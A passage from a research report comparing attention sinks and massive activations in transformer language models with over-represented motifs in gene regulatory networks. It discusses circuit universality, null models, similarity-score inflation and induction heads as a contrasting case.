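The excess of feed-forward loops has persisted as the data have improved. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* (2023) cites a count of about 700 in *E. coli*, compared with the 40 known in 2002. *Generation of Realistic Gene Regulatory Networks by Enriching for Feed-Forward Loops* (2022) found that the loop was the only over-represented three-gene motif in every network it studied, and that in each network, at least 99% of the loops shared a gene with another loop.

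Biologists still disagree about what the excess means. *Network hypermotifs in biological systems*, a 2026 review, describes motifs as "recurrent, functionally significant patterns", which makes function part of the definition, although the original definition referred only to frequency. *Organization of feed-forward loop motifs reveals architectural principles* (Gorochowski, Grierson and di Bernardo, 2018) instead calls the functional importance of motifs "often uncertain and contested", particularly because it may depend on the surrounding network. It cites simulations in which motifs had separate functions in networks evolved for simple tasks, but made sense only in context in networks evolved for complex tasks.

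Some research now examines how motifs combine. In the *E. coli* and yeast networks, Gorochowski and colleagues found that two of the 12 possible ways for a pair of feed-forward loops to overlap account for 80% to 90% of the cases. In one of the two, a regulator and its target jointly control several further genes. The researchers suggest that selection favours these clusters because they can switch genes on in a set order. But the same structure forms when one regulator in a bi-fan array begins to control the other, so it is unclear whether selection explains how common these clusters are, as it is for individual motifs.

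Few biologists now argue that motifs are simply functional modules or that their abundance is purely non-adaptive. Widder and colleagues reject both views, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that non-adaptive factors matter even though their results support selection. It is still unclear how much of the excess of motifs is due to selection and how much to non-adaptive processes, and the answer may differ between motifs, species and even copies of the same motif. Answering this question requires evidence about how a network evolved. *The Epistemology of Causal Selection*, a philosophical study of motif research, argues that knowing a system's present causal structure is sometimes not enough to identify the patterns that explain its behaviour, and that one may also need to know the processes that produced it.

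## What recurrence across models can show about function

Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, borrowed the idea of motifs from biology. Olah and colleagues kept seeing the same abstract patterns in the circuits of image models and called them circuit motifs. In one, a network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately and then merges the results. The researchers thought motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits, because understanding one motif helps explain every network that contains it.

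The same 2020 essay proposes the universality hypothesis, that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Its examples include curve detectors, units that respond to curved edges at a particular angle, which were found in four image networks of different designs. Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. They also warned that two features, such as detectors of fur and of dogs' bodies, can be strongly correlated without being the same.

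The hypothesis is only about which patterns recur, not which ones matter. Arguments about attention sinks often add that a pattern shared by many independently trained networks must be useful, a claim that needs separate evidence. Barbero and colleagues reason this way when they infer from the prevalence of sinks that sinks provide an important mechanism.

### Do networks learn the same circuits?

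*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes strong and weak forms of the universality hypothesis. The strong form is that all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. The weak form is that they share underlying principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways.

To test this, the team trained small networks to combine two elements of a mathematical group, for example to add hours on a clock or to apply two reorderings of five objects in succession. The networks learned to represent each element $a$ by a matrix $\rho(a)$, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two elements. They then score each possible answer $c$ by

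$$\text{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big),$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest for the correct answer. On a clock with $n$ hours, each matrix is a rotation, and the score becomes $2\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/n)$. Different values of $k$ give different versions of the method, and a network can combine several. Chughtai and colleagues found that their networks consistently used this method, but which matrices they used, how many, and the order in which they learned them varied with the random starting weights. This supports the weak form and counts against the strong one.

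Later studies disagree about even the weak form. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which networks trained on reorderings used a different method. But *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) re-examined networks that had seemed to add hours on a clock with unrelated circuits, and found that under certain conditions they all share one geometry. The answer depends partly on whether researchers compare features, circuits or algorithms, which they rarely distinguish. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, suggests comparing where a circuit is in each model and how its parts relate, since heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily.

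Evidence from larger models is similarly mixed. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* found that a few hundred features shared by two vision models were enough to reach 89% to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examined how language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare numbers, and found that the circuits differed between model families. Models in the Qwen family all relied on a small set of attention heads, while models from other families used circuits spread across many components.

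*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that models' representations converge as the models improve, even between text and image models. Its alignment score measures how much an item's nearest neighbours overlap between two models. The score rose with model quality but reached only 0.16 out of 1, and the paper leaves open whether that is high. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the upward trend weakens on larger test sets. However, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann et al., 2026) found that the trend continues in newer models if the image captions are clean and informative.

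By these standards, attention sinks are at most weakly universal. Nearly all conventional language models have them, but models differ in the layer where the sinks appear, the channels that hold the massive activations, and the tokens that trigger them.

### Related models are not independent samples

Related species or languages resemble each other partly because they share ancestors. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) explains that ignoring this biases a comparison, because close relatives have had less time to diverge. Comparative methods correct for this bias by using the family tree to estimate how much resemblance descent alone would produce.

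A standard formula gives a sense of how much information is lost. If any two of $n$ models have a correlation of $r$ in some measurement, their average is about as informative as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

independent models. For seven models with a correlation of 0.8, this is 1.2. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise it above 1.25. The 0.8 is only an illustration, but the seven Llama and Qwen models in the vocabulary test have nearly the same architecture, so a high value is plausible.

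Claims about all language models often rest on samples of related models. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same text, and said they believed their examples represented neuron families that exist in all large language models. Murphy and Brostow (2026) were more careful in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, comparing 23 language models only across families because models within a family share training text, tokenizers and training recipes. Even models from different families usually share softmax attention, a residual stream and an optimizer like Adam.

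The most informative comparisons are with distant designs. BERT and vision transformers have sinks without a causal mask, but they still use softmax attention. Mamba is more distant because it does not use softmax attention. However, its state sink arises from a different mechanism, so it is weak evidence that unrelated architectures converge on the same solution.

Results from Mamba-2 also show that a recurring signal may not identify the parts of a model responsible for an effect. Jiang and Zhang disabled the heads that respond specifically to the BOS token and found that predictions just after it became much worse. They then disabled a set of strongly active heads that had only 13 of 254 heads in common with the first set, and predictions worsened at least as much.

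### By-products can recur too

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that behaviour shared by many systems should depend mainly on what those systems have in common. This is often a reason to expect networks to reflect the structure of their data. But most language models also share softmax, the residual stream and the optimizer, and a side effect of any of these would recur across models as reliably as a useful circuit.

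Suppose a pattern would appear in 95% of models if it were useful and in 90% if it were only a by-product of their shared design. Someone who considers the two explanations equally likely and then finds the pattern in one model should raise the probability that it is useful from 50% to only 51%. Finding it in more models of the same design would add very little, because a by-product would appear in them for the same reason.

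Biology has an example in which a by-product must recur. T cells, which are part of the immune system, have to respond to molecules of high enough quality, meaning roughly that they bind for long enough, regardless of how many there are. François, Hemery and colleagues (2015), in *Phenotypic spandrel*, prove that any smoothly responding network that does this also has a drawback called antagonism, in which molecules just below the threshold suppress the response to those that reach it. In their simplest model, the cell's signal is the average quality of the molecules present,

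$$T=\frac{\sum_n L_n\,\mu_n}{\sum_n L_n},$$

where $L_n$ is the number of molecules with quality $\mu_n$. If the threshold is 4, then 100 molecules of quality 4 trigger a response. Adding 100 molecules of quality 3 lowers the signal to 3.5 and stops it. Simulated evolution produced antagonism every time, although selection favoured only the ability to tell molecules apart.

The proof that softmax attention needs a sink for the trigger task has the same form, since both proofs show that a network can't perform a certain function without a certain pattern. But the sink helps perform the function by keeping the output at zero, whereas antagonism hinders the function it accompanies. So proving that a pattern always accompanies a function doesn't show that the pattern helps perform it.

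### Null models for trained networks

Untrained networks can serve as a null model because whatever they share with trained ones can't result from learning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues used them to test sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). A sparse autoencoder describes each of a model's internal vectors as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope each entry stands for a concept.

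The team trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens of text, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each autoencoder's dictionary had 64 times as many entries as the model's vectors have channels, but only 32 could be active at once. For 100 entries per autoencoder, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an explanation and then used it to judge whether examples marked the right tokens. The team repeated this on models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

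In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the autoencoder scores for trained and randomized weights overlapped. A control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared scored near chance. High scores therefore don't show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. In the trained model, however, autoencoder entries from later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the randomized models they still responded to only one or a few.

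Other patterns do pass this test. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) scored the dimensions of 162 trained vision models by how widely they recur in the other models. The average score was 0.196, compared with 0.030 for random noise and 0.031 for the main components of the raw pixels. Among trained models, the score also correlated strongly (0.74) with how well a model predicts activity in a visual area of the brain, compared with only 0.06 among untrained models.

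Attention sinks are also absent from untrained models. With small random weights, attention scores are close to zero, so attention is nearly even. Gu and colleagues first saw sinks after more than 1,000 training steps, so softmax alone doesn't produce them. But training creates both useful circuits and by-products, so comparison with an untrained network can't show which of these sinks are.

Random inputs are another null model. Most sinks persist on random tokens, which shows that they don't depend on the meaning of the text. But if sinks let heads add nothing when no token is relevant, meaningless text should produce many of them, so their persistence isn't evidence against a function.

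The most informative control is to retrain a model with one component changed. The two sigmoid models differed only in whether their attention weights had a fixed total, so comparing them isolated the fixed total as one cause of sinks. The experiment that lengthened the key bias's value vector came closer to testing function, because heads stopped using the bias as a sink once attending to it was no longer harmless. It resembles the simulation of gene networks in which filters rarely evolved when short signals did no harm.

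### How outliers distort similarity scores

Many studies of convergence use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same set of inputs. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the two models' vectors for these inputs, with each model's average vector subtracted, then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert}.$$

A score of 1 means that the arrangements are the same except for rotation and scale. If one input has a vector 1,000 times as long as the others in both models, that vector dominates all three terms and brings the score close to 1, regardless of how the other inputs are arranged. Including the first token of a text could have this effect.

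Researchers have measured such inflation within single networks. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared words by averaging the vectors of their tokens. Nearly every pair of words, even random pairs, had a cosine similarity of about 1.000 because one early token dominated each average, so the study then excluded the first position. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) found a similar effect in image networks, where a few inputs with very long vectors made many layers look alike. Removing those inputs eliminated the resemblance.

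Between models, outliers had the opposite effect, lowering the measured similarity. Murphy and Brostow compared language models using the vectors of words at the ends of text snippets, which largely avoids the first token. The average CKA was 0.76 with the original activations and 0.88 after they clipped the largest values. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) suggests why, showing that irrelevant noise in one network can lower its CKA with an otherwise identical one. Outliers probably raise the score when they occur on the same inputs in both models and lower it when they vary differently in each model.

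A larger source of inflation has nothing to do with outliers. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA between unrelated representations grows with the number of channels relative to the number of inputs. For independent random vectors with $d$ channels and $n$ inputs, their result implies a score of roughly

$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 4,096 channels and 200 inputs, this is 0.95. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) points out that an existing method for identifying copied language models uses 200 inputs. Gröger and colleagues correct for chance by shuffling the pairing of inputs between the two models. This removed most of the reported convergence in global measures, but the models still represented the same items as close neighbours. Murphy and Brostow used a version of CKA that removes this bias, so the bias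 doesn't explain their scores.

### Induction heads as a contrasting case

Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by copying the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Like sinks, they recur in many language models, but the evidence about their function is much more specific than the evidence about the function of sinks.

Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in 2021. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. A head in an early layer has already added to the vector for "Lovelace" the information that the preceding token was "Ada". At the second "Ada", an induction head in a later layer uses that information to attend to "Lovelace" and raises its probability as the next token. The account predicts that loss will fall when a random sequence is repeated. With a vocabulary of 50,000 equally likely tokens, no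 model can get an average loss below about 10.8 nats on the first pass, but working induction heads can bring it close to zero on the second.

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues linked induction heads to in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve later predictions. The heads formed during a short period of training when this ability improved sharply. When the researchers changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily, the improvement shifted to match. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, most of their evidence was correlational.

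*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes later work on why the change is so sudden. Researchers used clamping, which holds chosen activations at set values during training. They found that three parts of the circuit develop gradually and that their interaction produces the abrupt change.

Induction heads differ from sinks mainly in that their function can be defined without mentioning attention. One can test whether a model continues repeated sequences, then disable the heads and see whether that ability suffers more than others. A no-op has no such behaviour of its own, because its contribution depends on what the head would otherwise have added. Removing the first-token sink from Llama-2 disturbs many heads at once and damages nearly all the model's predictions, which shows that the model depends on the sink but doesn't identify a particular ability the sink supports.

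More localized tests do support some proposed functions of sinks. In vision transformers, for example, editing no-op and broadcast sinks had the predicted effects. But no particular ability is known to improve sharply when sinks form, and models with gates predict text just as well with few sinks. The specific wiring of induction heads may also be replaceable, since another mechanism could do the same copying, but their function is better established because copying is easy to measure.

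Extreme values can also have a specific function. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studied last-layer channels that take extreme values for most inputs. These channels are outlier features, not massive activations. They occur in many models, but the much stronger evidence that they have a function is the paper's account of how they combine with the output matrix to favour frequent words.

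### Comparing sinks with network motifs

Olah and colleagues borrowed the idea of a motif, and Erden and Faltings (2025) liken gradient descent to natural selection in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*. Neither work discusses attention sinks. The matches in the table are this report's inferences from the evidence in the two fields.

| Point | Network motifs | Sinks and massive activations |
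|---|---|---|
| Null model | Randomized wiring also removes the effects of duplication | Untrained networks also lack the by-products of training |
| Related copies | One new arrow can complete 50 feed-forward loops | Many models inherit nearly the same design |
| Origin without a benefit | Duplicating a regulator and its target creates a bi-fan | Strong gradients may lengthen the first token's vector |
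| Later use | Duplicated regulators can take on different tasks | Later layers adapt to a constant that is always present |
| Dependence on surroundings | A bi-fan's behaviour depends on how the target combines its inputs | A sink's effect depends on its value vector |
| Other solutions | A diamond can also filter out short signals | A gate can also silence a head |

The two fields are most alike in how a pattern's effect can depend on its surroundings. In both, researchers first counted a pattern that is easy to see and later found that its effect can vary with details the count doesn't include.

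The comparison with gene networks is weakest for origins. Gene duplication creates bi-fans whether or not the cell has any use for them. Softmax doesn't create sinks in this way, because they form during training and largely disappear when heads have another way to add nothing. Sinks are therefore more like the filters that evolved under selection in the simulated gene networks. The extra magnitude of massive activations is a better candidate for a by-product, because it seems to bring no benefit.

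### Where the comparison breaks down

Gradient descent has no close counterpart to genetic drift, because each step follows the slope of the loss on the current batch of text, and a change that doesn't affect the loss receives no gradient. Chance still enters through the starting weights and the order of the data, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes the emergence of massive activations as stochastic. Weight decay also changes weights without regard to the model's predictions. But pure drift, which Lynch proposed as an explanation for gene networks, is much less plausible as an explanation for sinks.

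This doesn't rule out by-products. A step that improves predictions can also lengthen a vector, just as selection for one trait can change another.

Training also differs from evolution in its source of variation. According to Erden and Faltings, gradient descent acts like selection on a large pool of random starting weights, strengthening useful patterns and weakening others. Evolution keeps producing new variation through mutation and duplication, while ordinary training never replenishes the pool. Standard training has no step that copies a working circuit, so duplication, which best explains many bi-fans, has no equivalent within a single model. The nearest equivalent is developers reusing a successful design.

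The most useful difference from evolution is that researchers can retrain a transformer on the same data with a different attention function. Biologists cannot repeat the history of yeast without its genome duplication, so they must rely on simulations, short laboratory experiments and comparisons between species. The main limit on retraining is cost. Qiu, Huang and colleagues ran their comparisons on models of up to 24 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of Kimi K3.
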